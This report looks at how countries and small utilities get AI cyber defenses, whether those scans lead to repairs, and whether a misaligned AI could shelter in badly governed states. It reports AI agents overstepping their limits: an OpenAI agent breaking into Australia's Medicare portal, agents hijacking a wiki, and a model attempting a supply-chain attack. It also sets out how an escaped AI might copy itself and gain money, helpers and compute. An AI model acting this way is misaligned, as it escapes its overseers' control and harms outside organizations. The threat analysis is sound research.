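A country can avoid asking anyone by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody can switch that copy off. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models so far, and British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability a week later. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

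| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in a browser component that the model could exploit to run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The network test gives a rough idea of the delay. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. In July Kimi K3 got just past halfway through another simulation. If the two simulations are about equally hard, the best open-weight model was roughly four months behind the best public ones, or more if those models had got well past halfway. The gap looks wider for writing exploits, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, while the best closed models achieved it about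 half the time. That delay can't be measured until an open-weight model catches up.

These tests measure skill at attack, and defense takes somewhat different skills. A model that is poor at exploiting a flaw may still be good at finding and fixing it. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the right-hand column shows results for tools that most countries can't get. Defenders outside the restricted programs must choose between a public model whose safeguards make it refuse much security work and an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which will attempt that work and may well be better for some tasks.

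Kimi K3 is expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory when compressed to half a byte each, which is common practice. The model therefore needs at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars before power, cooling and staff.

For a country that scans its code only occasionally, paying a company for access to its model can be far cheaper than buying a server to run an open-weight one. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. A hypothetical scan that reads 200 million tokens and writes 20 million would cost $5,000 + $2,500 = $7,500. At an assumed price of $400,000, the server alone costs as much as 53 such scans. A government can also rent computing power for an open-weight model, but if the data center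 is abroad, the government still depends on a foreign company.

Attackers can download the same file. In the tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and a company can't recall a model it has published. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, points out that an EU regulator can require a developer to appoint a representative in Europe, but copies of the model will circulate anyway.

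Defenders without access to restricted models get open-weight models on the same day as criminals do. A criminal can start using one that evening, while a ministry may first need to order a server, find people to run it and get permission to scan its own systems. Closed models don't prevent all misuse, either. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations by falsely presenting the work as a security test.

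Dependence on China is another drawback. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing future models, for instance after someone uses one against Chinese interests. Copies already in use would keep working but fall further behind each month.

### Build, pool or staff

Governments disagree about how to spend additional money. The most ambitious option is to build a national frontier model. Supporters can point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its decades-long alliance with the United States.

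The comparison makes AI projects look better than they are, because a navigation satellite is useful for years, while a frontier model is overtaken in months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and they note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such work. At those rates, a country that takes three years to reach the leaders' current spending would by then be spending between an eighth and a forty-third as much as the leaders.

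Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost every state should give up on training frontier models and seek control over narrower things, such as where models run and who handles the data. They would also have states negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and spend steadily on ordinary security. CEPS wants the EU to be able to test models for offensive ability, so that it doesn't have to wait for an American company to tell it what threatens its infrastructure. Either plan costs much less than training a frontier model, but a guarantee of access is only as reliable as the government behind it, and the June order gave no weight to alliances.

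Countries could also pool their resources. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Cost alone justifies sharing a server, since a country with few scans would leave its own idle most of the week. Countries already share some defensive work. ITU reports that several use a joint response team for their banks, and that 140 took part in its regional exercises in 2023.

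But neighboring countries in a pool may not trust each other with lists of unrepaired flaws in their power grids, because an attacker could use those lists. Members would also have to agree whose systems come first. Even the EU, the strongest pool of middle powers, spent weeks asking for Mythos and three more months arranging to use it. It did get access, which no African government is known to have done on its own.

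The third answer is to start with people and institutions. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) considers access to frontier AI together with a country's institutional capacity. The case for putting capacity first is strong in countries that have little of it. A competent response team can switch to another model if a foreign government withdraws the first one. It is also useful without AI, because the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have mostly relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI attackers are still noisy and fairly easy to detect, but a country needs staff monitoring its networks to catch them.

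The weakness of this plan is that training a team and giving it authority over other ministries takes years, while Anthropic's forecast leaves only months. A government might also use the need for better institutions as a reason to put off everything else.

Whether a country should first secure access to frontier AI or build a team to act on its findings depends on the staff it already has. France and South Korea have people who could start using a model within weeks, so reliable access is worth paying and bargaining for. In most of the 55 countries without a national response team, the best model, even if it were free, would find flaws faster than anyone could deal with them. These countries would gain more from a small team with the power to make ministries install patches, and that team could begin with whatever model it is allowed to use.

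## Do programs for under-resourced defenders close the gap?

By November 2026, at least seven American programs offered free or subsidized security help to organizations such as water utilities, hospitals and town governments. Two supplied frontier models, and a third was developing automated repair tools for hospitals. The other four mostly offered conventional monitoring, equipment and training, which a utility whose pump controllers have no password probably needs before AI tools.

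### From access to protection

Differential access means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and build on it in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). A developer can restrict attackers' access, help defenders get access, or do both. It might release low-risk tools to everyone, vet the users of riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few trusted defenders.

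In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection at the organizations that needed it most. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if someone uses the time it provides to make and distribute a vaccine. The comparison understates the ongoing work defensive AI requires, because a utility has to act on a security tool's warnings every week, while a vaccinated person can go months without doing anything further.

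Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market alone will supply under-resourced defenders with defensive AI. Small utilities and hospitals are scattered customers with little money, so security vendors have little reason to build products for them, and AI developers don't know their equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to organize the work of choosing whom to help first, turning models into usable tools, and getting the tools installed.

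A program can start with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or with operators whose failure would do the most harm, such as power and water companies. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long each service takes to restore. A grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours, but a damaged water plant can take days. These priorities can conflict, because a cloud provider may serve millions of customers but no village water systems.

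Developers could turn a model into a tool for waterworks by first testing it on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a plant's control system, where it can fail without cutting off anyone's water. Operators would point out where the tool doesn't fit their routines, and developers would revise it. The tool would then move to a real plant, where staff would approve its important actions until it had proved reliable.

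According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to stage attacks on a simulated water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The method could help testers find weaknesses faster, but it is a proof of concept. Defendify (2026), a security company, reports that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Vanderbilt University are building simulated copies of small utilities' systems to test automated defenses.

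Someone then has to get the finished tool running on site. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside utility and hospital staff, and perhaps training more of them through a national service program. The Department of Agriculture's circuit rider program already does something similar in rural America, with technicians who travel between small water systems. In August 2026 the American Water Works Association (AWWA (2026)) asked Congress to extend that program to cybersecurity and to renew federal security grants for state and local governments.

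### What the seven programs offer

| Program | Recipients | Offer | Money | Duration | Results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | Utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | AI models, training, technical help | $1 billion in credit | Six months, as a target | Repairs at water systems under an earlier $1 million offer |
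| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | Companies that secure infrastructure for others | AI models, onsite engineers, threat research | — | — | Several partners already fixing flaws, by Anthropic's account |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos, SANS Institute) | US utilities with under $100 million in yearly revenue | Monitoring tools, installation, training | $10 million | No time limit | 500 places announced in October |
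| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas) | Texas water and wastewater utilities | Vendors' help with finding flaws and strengthening defenses | Free to utilities | Six months | Pilot still running |
| Project Lifeline 250 (White House and South Carolina) | Rural hospitals | Network defense, backup technology, checks on high-risk devices | Free to hospitals | Six months | Pilot still running |
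| Water Watch Center (National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin) | Small water utilities | Intrusion detection and advice | Free to utilities | — | Help for utilities in 26 states |
| UPGRADE (ARPA-H) | Hospitals | Automated tools that find and patch flaws | Over $40 million | — | Tools in development in June |

Anthropic's program relies on companies that already have infrastructure customers. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists Accenture, the industrial security firm Dragos and the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation among the founding partners. The partners will use Anthropic's models and engineers to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The program comes closest to covering all three tasks, but Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and Sabin finds it unclear how the partners will test and install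 fixes without disrupting a utility's operations.

The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation focuses more on installation. Participating utilities get Dragos software that identifies the devices on their network and suggests how to deal with weaknesses, Greig reports. Accenture configures the software and supports the utilities afterwards, and the SANS Institute trains their staff.

The two White House pilots also send vendors to help. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and Dragos among the companies taking part in Texas. An AI that finds flaws can't keep a hospital's care going after a successful attack. The hospital pilot includes backup technology to do that and began on October 26, according to MeriTalk.

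The Water Watch Center pays security firms to monitor and advise rural utilities (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). UPGRADE, from the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, is still building its tools. It brings together equipment manufacturers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and one team is building digital twins of whole hospitals.

### How many defenders get help?

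The foundation's first phase has 500 places for more than 50,000 eligible utilities, so it covers under 1% of them. If 97% of community water systems fall under the foundation's revenue limit, the same share as for utilities in general, about 48,500 of them qualify, and wastewater, electric and gas utilities bring the total above 50,000. The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative also gives a broader count of 150,000 water and wastewater utilities, which would put coverage at about 0.3%.

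More than 100 water systems had contacted the Water Watch Center by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). Even if all of them enrolled, they would be about 0.2% of the roughly 45,500 small systems the center is meant to serve. DEF CON Franklin, the hacker group that helped found the center, had spent two years recruiting nearly 450 volunteers and pairing many of them with utilities in seven states. Their work strengthened individual utilities but couldn't be scaled up to the rest, so the center turned to commercial monitoring firms.

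The foundation's $10 million, spread over 500 utilities, comes to $20,000 each. The same help for 50,000 utilities would cost $1 billion, the amount OpenAI has committed. But OpenAI's commitment is credit for its own products, so a utility can't spend it on a new controller or a contractor's visit to the pumping station. A small waterworks might struggle to use even $20,000 of credit, since it writes little software for an AI to check.

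StateScoop reports that Anthropic is separately offering up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000. If every award were that large, the credits would cover at most 150 governments.

Pilots are meant to be small, and the organizers of several hope to expand them. If, hypothetically, the foundation admitted 500 utilities in its first year and doubled its intake every year after that, it would pass a total of 50,000 in the seventh year. Anthropic expects other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview long before then.

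None of the seven programs is specifically for poorer countries. In September, OpenAI planned to extend its offer to partner countries within weeks, and an earlier OpenAI plan proposed sharing its cyber models with allied democracies over time. Those partners and allies may not include poor countries. Ee and Kraprayoon write that foreign defenders would need engineers and adapted tools as well as credits. A country with no national response team would probably need that help even more.

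### Flaws found and flaws fixed

More scanning protects these organizations only if someone fixes the flaws it finds, and fixes to open-source software have fallen far behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public records from September 8 and November 2. Over those eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed, bringing the total fixed to 217.

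The true number of repairs is probably higher, and Anthropic's own summary puts it at 629. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. Such entries usually appear once a patch exists. More than 1,600 other findings were duplicates, and others may have fixed many of those flaws without Anthropic getting credit.

Anthropic is also short of people to check the findings. By October 8 it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, according to Poireault. A new free service, OSS Scanner, also sends maintainers reports that no human has reviewed.

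Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had reviewed by November 6, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and he was undecided on nine. That is much worse than the 94% accuracy Anthropic reports for findings that outside reviewers checked. Curl may not be typical, because many researchers have already searched its code and few easy flaws are left, but false reports still take up volunteers' time.

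A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. At that rate, a volunteer working on one flaw at a time would fix 26 in a year.

Larger organizations seem to be coping better. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies normally disclose a flaw in their own product when they release the patch, so the jump suggests they were fixing far more flaws too. It doesn't show how many customers installed the patches.

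Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity tracked. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that many patches arrived before attackers found the flaws, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

Public bodies with their own security staff can also find flaws and fix them. ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, used an OpenAI model to check the open-source program Vulnerability-Lookup. The model helped them find four flaws, all since repaired, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The worst could have let an attacker reuse an old account-recovery link to take over a user's account. This is only one project, so the perfect repair rate means little. OpenAI had offered the EU access to the model in the spring, but negotiations took months,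 and the EU gained access in July.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that British government teams found more than 400 flaws during a series of AI hackathons. Departments used their existing procedures to check and repair the flaws, but a town with two technical employees has no such procedures.

ENISA (2026) recommends moving resources from finding flaws to deciding which ones matter and repairing them. Anthropic's early funding heavily favored finding flaws. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that it consisted of up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Maintainers can use credits to help write patches, but not as salary.

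### Can vendors protect defenders who do nothing?

If the companies that make and monitor a utility's systems adopt defensive AI, the utility may benefit without adopting any itself. In September, for example, Poland's national response team found six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, with help from OpenAI's models, and checked each one on real systems. A clinic that owns one of these routers can benefit from a fix without taking part in the search or knowing about it.

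How much the clinic or utility still has to do depends on the weakness:

| Weakness | What an outside company can do | What the utility still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a cloud email service | Repair it for every customer | Nothing |
| Flaw in office software | Send an automatic update | Leave updates on and restart the machines |
| Flaw in a supported pump controller | Write and test a patch | Stop the pump, install the patch and check the program |
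| Flaw in an unsupported controller | Watch the network for attacks | Isolate or replace the controller |
| Controller with no password | Notice it in a scan | Set a password and take the controller off the internet |
| Program that a local contractor wrote | Search the code with AI | Find someone to repair it |

The claim that vendors can protect weak defenders holds well for the first two rows. In the other rows, even a vendor with perfect AI would still depend on the utility's staff or contractors. Most of the controllers that attackers reached in July 2026 belong in the fifth row.

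A managed service can take over some of the local work. Defendify, for example, monitors its customers' systems around the clock, trains their staff and assigns each customer an adviser. But paying a specialist doesn't guarantee fast patching. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to patch critical systems. A utility that outsources patching to such a provider could wait longer than one that relies on a single diligent employee to do it.

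Vendors also face delays in getting defensive AI, which add to their customers' delays. Makers of operational technology complained of being left out when Anthropic first chose who would get Mythos, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Rockwell's place in Anthropic's new program became public only in October, six months after the first partners got the model.

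Dragos joined Glasswing to look for flaws in the platform it sells to infrastructure operators. The company notes that most AI tools for finding flaws were developed for ordinary computers, while industrial software stays in service much longer. A flaw that the vendor misses, or that the customer never patches, can therefore remain in a plant for many years.

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that defenders can gain ground by using AI systematically on the code they write, the commercial software they deploy, and their detection and response. A small utility can leave nearly all the work on code and commercial software to its suppliers. It can also outsource detection, but its own staff must still be able to answer the phone at night and switch the pumps to manual.

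### When the credits run out

Much of the free help is due to end in early 2027. OpenAI wants recipients to use up its credit by about March. The Texas pilot should finish around the end of February, and the South Carolina pilot around the end of April. Those dates fall within the period when Anthropic expects other companies to catch up with Mythos Preview, so some utilities may lose their subsidy just as attackers get better tools.

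The loss would matter less if a utility had spent the credit on lasting improvements. A repaired program or a disconnected modem still protects the utility after the subsidy ends, but monitoring stops when nobody pays for it. The foundation's offer has no time limit, so participants could plan further ahead, although they would depend on three sponsors continuing to provide the service.

The programs also share suppliers. Dragos takes part in the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, the Texas pilot and Anthropic's program, and it uses Anthropic's products. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain threat in March, Dragos's chief executive said Dragos would keep using those products unless the government formally ordered it to stop, according to Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won’t Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026). If a vendor's monitoring tools came to rely on Claude,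 such an order could weaken the defenses of waterworks that had never dealt with Anthropic.

European defenders have the same problem on a larger scale. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic that French rules for trusted cloud services can't guarantee access to a technology if another government blocks its export.

A widely used security product also attracts attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, where many security products sit. An attacker who broke into a monitoring firm might gain access to hundreds of utilities through its software. The Water Watch Center works with five monitoring firms, so a break-in at one would not necessarily expose every utility in the program.

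## Could a misaligned AI find shelter with badly governed states or operators?

A misaligned AI that escaped its developer would still have to run on somebody's computers, and the owner could switch them off. To keep running, it would need shelter, meaning computing power, money to pay for it, people to do what software can't, and protection from anyone trying to shut it down. A state with weak police or corrupt officials might supply some of these but not others. Whether a sheltered AI could then take over is a separate question.

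### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of how AI systems might copy themselves and operate without anyone's permission. In its scenario, a model escapes or someone steals it, and the copies earn money, for instance through email fraud. They use the money to buy more computing power and spread across hidden sites that authorities struggle to find. METR saw no decisive barrier to this, and thought the copies might eventually do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The analysis was about whether this was feasible, and its estimates were rough.

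Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested models on parts of such a scenario. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded over 60% of the time. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access afterwards.

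AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It could try again after a failure, but each failed attempt might alert someone.

The tests also used simplified tasks, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. AISI designed them to support a claim that a model lacks the full capability, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't complete the whole process. A model that passes might still fail outside the laboratory, so the tests become less informative as scores rise.

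The 60% figure is probably too low for current models. AISI's blog listed no newer self-replication result in late November 2026, but AISI had reported in May that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. It also disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack. An agent that oversteps a test's limits isn't necessarily trying to survive or copy itself, but the incident in AISI's test makes it harder to assume that models will stay where their operators put them.

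### How long criminal havens last

Human criminals need much the same things as a fugitive AI, so their history gives some idea of how useful a haven would be. Ransomware groups such as REvil and LockBit had leading members in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens and has rarely prosecuted hackers who attack only foreigners. CyberBunker, a hosting company that rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints about them, operated from a former military bunker in Germany. In Southeast Asia, gangs run guarded scam compounds where workers, many of them trafficking victims, defraud people online.

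| Haven | Lasted | What ended or interrupted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, Russia | 2019 to January 2022 | Foreign agencies disrupted its servers, then Russia arrested members at Washington's request | Russia invaded Ukraine a month later and cooperation stopped |
| LockBit, Russia | 2019 to February 2024 | Police from ten countries seized its servers | The group was back online within a week |
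| CyberBunker, Germany | 2013 to September 2019 | Hundreds of police raided the bunker | A court convicted its operators |
| Online gambling in Sihanoukville, Cambodia | Until 2019 | The government banned it, apparently under pressure from Beijing | Large scam compounds soon filled the country |
| Large scam compounds, Cambodia | About 2020 to 2026 | American and Chinese pressure led to mass closures | Smaller sites appeared |

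Cambodia's cyberscam compounds survived for years partly because powerful people profited from them. Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds* cites an estimate of $12.5–19 billion in yearly revenue and a US State Department report that senior officials and business elites were reportedly involved.

Foreign governments forced Cambodia to crack down on its scam compounds. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cambodia has closed almost 200 scam centers in crackdown* (2026) dates the campaign to late 2025, after the United States indicted an alleged scam boss whom China then extradited. The United States also gave Cambodia 90 days to act as part of a deal for lower tariffs, according to The Business Times' *After the raids, Asia's billion-dollar scam trade flickers back*. By August 2026, Cambodia claimed to have shut more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects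 for trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026).

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026) agree that many compounds appear to have closed, but one says the government has done little to punish the elites who protected the compounds. Kampot Province also had only about 1,300 civilian and military police, too few to detain the 6,000 to 7,000 people who left one compound there. A researcher told Bloomberg News, in an article carried by The Business Times, that some bosses had merely moved their workers to hotels until the police checks were over.

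Foreign governments have less leverage over scam compounds in Myanmar than over those in Cambodia. Toh's *US Cyberscam Crackdown May End Cambodian Honeymoon* quotes a campaigner who says that compounds in Myanmar multiply in areas held by armed groups traditionally allied with the military. Tariff threats can put pressure on Cambodia's government but mean little to these groups.

These havens lasted between two and six years, but a misaligned AI might not get that long. Scams and ransomware hurt scattered victims, and the major powers had other priorities. If the United States and China both believed an AI threatened them, they would probably press its host sooner and much harder. They would still have trouble with a nuclear-armed state that sheltered the AI deliberately. Good policing alone doesn't rule out a haven, because a capable government can choose to provide one, as Russia does by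 tolerating ransomware.

### Money, helpers and protection

Weak governance makes it easier to earn money from scams and launder it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses from such scams at $88.3–114.1 billion in 2025, so a misaligned AI could buy a lot of computing with even a small share. Keeping the money is harder, since Cambodia's protection did not stop American investigators from freezing funds they could trace. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized $15 billion in bitcoin linked to scams that a Cambodian conglomerate had allegedly run. The following April it restricted over $700 million more in cryptocurrency from suspected scams.

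Human help is easier to find. The UN estimates that at least 100,000 people worked in Cambodia's scam industry, and managers willing to hold workers captive might also work for an AI that paid them. Such helpers could lend their identities, receive equipment and bribe officials. Many people left the compounds before the police arrived, apparently after tip-offs. An AI could also hire people online anywhere, including people who don't know who employs them. It would therefore need a haven mainly for work that law-abiding helpers would refuse or report.

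But human helpers can betray an AI. In February 2022 Conti, another ransomware group with members in Russia, publicly backed the invasion of Ukraine. Someone promptly leaked its internal messages, and the group shut down about three months later.

These havens were best at providing protection from shutdown, though they protected people better than machines. LockBit's alleged leader was still free in Russia after police had seized the group's servers in Europe and elsewhere, so he could replace them. An AI whose only copies were on those servers would be gone, so it would need copies in several places. That would require copying itself to other machines and staying on them, the skills AISI found weakest in 2025.

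### Where the chips are

A misaligned AI that moved its operations to a poor, badly governed state would probably have very little of the computing power a frontier model needs. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and two countries control most of the computing power used to train leading models.

A misaligned AI could still conceivably find a small refuge. A hundred eight-chip servers, each able to run a model as large as Kimi K3, would cost $40 million at an assumed $400,000 apiece and draw more than a megawatt. Cambodia's scam industry could have bought them with about 0.3% of its lowest estimated yearly revenue. The buyers would also need a willing supplier, steady power, cooling and engineers. American export rules make large purchases risky, although smugglers have moved restricted chips to China.

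Even then, the refuge would have 800 chips, while the largest AI data centers have hundreds of thousands. The AI might survive there, but it could do far less work than its opponents' models, which would keep improving.

Badly defended operators have the same limitation. A village waterworks or district hospital has ordinary office computers, which can't run a frontier model at a useful speed. They could store a copy, but it would do nothing until someone loaded it onto suitable hardware.

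Rich countries may therefore be the better refuge, because chips are concentrated there. Their cloud companies rent out AI servers to many customers, and an AI with money and a false identity might pass as an ordinary customer. Criminals already break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Hosting companies that serve criminals have also operated in rich countries. CyberBunker chose Germany, and in 2025 Dutch police seized servers in Amsterdam from Zservers, a Russian company that had served the ransomware group LockBit.

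A misaligned AI might find shelter without leaving its developer. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 work on "rogue deployments," in which a model runs without authorization inside an AI company. The company already has the model and the chips, so the AI wouldn't need money or a way to smuggle itself out.

A misaligned AI running in a rich country would have little protection once somebody noticed it. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, and courts can order it to. The AI could try to get around this by renting computers in rich countries while its helpers stayed in a haven, much as ransomware groups have done. Stricter identity checks on customers who rent AI servers would make that harder, and rich countries could introduce them without help from badly governed states.

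### Who noticed the Medicare intrusion?

How long an AI could hide in a rich country depends on who is watching. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and was researching medical spending as its assigned task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

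| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs |
| September 11 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, sees the email in a daily check |
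| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government did not detect the breach on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

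The agent did little damage. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system holding data the government considered non-sensitive. It may therefore have had less monitoring than more important systems.

There is also no sign that the agent was seeking shelter. It was looking for statistics to complete a task, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had gained lasting access to the server. Nothing in the published account suggests that it tried to copy itself or obtain money.

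The case is more worrying as evidence about detection. Australia is rich and has a capable national cyber agency, yet it learned of the intrusion only because the developer had kept records of what its agent did. If a stolen or escaped copy ran on someone else's computers, the developer would have no such records. Developers also don't always volunteer what they find. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

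In November, Australia announced that it would create a regulator and make companies report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A reporting duty could shorten a delay like the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion and its email, but not the weeks before the discovery, when nobody had noticed the intrusion.

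## Does one weak defender make a takeover easier?

A town that leaves its pump controllers without passwords makes it easier for an attacker to cut off the town's water. Whether this also makes an AI takeover easier depends on how many defenders the AI has to defeat. If breaching any one of them is enough, the weakest town endangers everyone. If the AI must also defeat the best-protected government, the town's passwords may make no difference. Economists developed much of the theory for this kind of problem while studying who pays for things a whole community shares.

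### Low dykes and single prizes

A public good, such as flood protection, benefits everyone in a community once it exists. Economists had usually assumed that its amount is the sum of what people contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a dyke along part of the shore, the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Under his best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution, as when many people search for a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

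Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these rules to computer systems. In his model, a system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts of the people who maintain it. Person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. If efforts add up, or if only the highest effort counts, the person with the highest ratio *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ does all the work. If only the lowest effort counts, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because nobody else gains by working harder than that person. Such a system becomes less reliable as more people join, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio.

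A small utility is a good candidate for the lowest ratio of benefit to cost from security spending, because security costs a lot relative to its budget and much of the harm from a breach falls on other people. If breaching one such utility were enough for a takeover, a bank would waste money by improving its own defenses and would do better to pay for the utility's.

If one strong defender could prevent a takeover, each government might leave the job to another. Hirshleifer showed that communities tend to provide too little of a public good, and that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule and milder under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this pattern (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

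Neither rule was about AI, but both carry over. A takeover attempt can depend on the world's defenders in three ways:

- In the weakest-link case, the least protected defender determines the outcome for all.
- In the threshold case, the attacker must defeat a minimum number or share of defenders.
- In the strongest-defender case, one sufficiently capable defender is enough to prevent the outcome for all.

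Suppose the attacker must defeat *k* of *n* defenders, ranked from weakest to strongest. It will pick the *k* weakest, so it needs just enough skill to defeat the defender in position *k*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the weakest-link case, and *k* = *n* gives the strongest-defender case. If *k* is 60, making the weakest defender even weaker doesn't reduce the skill the attacker needs.

Lohn found that some writers on cyber conflict say attackers have the advantage because they need only one success, while others say defenders have it because attackers must penetrate every defense. Both can be true, since an attacker may have to get through several layers of defense at any one company but can choose among thousands of companies in a country.

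### A hundred operators

Real attacks also involve luck, so it helps to work with probabilities. Imagine 100 operators of power, water and similar services. An AI attacks all of them once. Ninety are strong, with a 1% chance of a breach, and ten are weak, with a 20% chance. Assume for now that the outcomes are independent, so that a breach at one operator makes a breach at another no more likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

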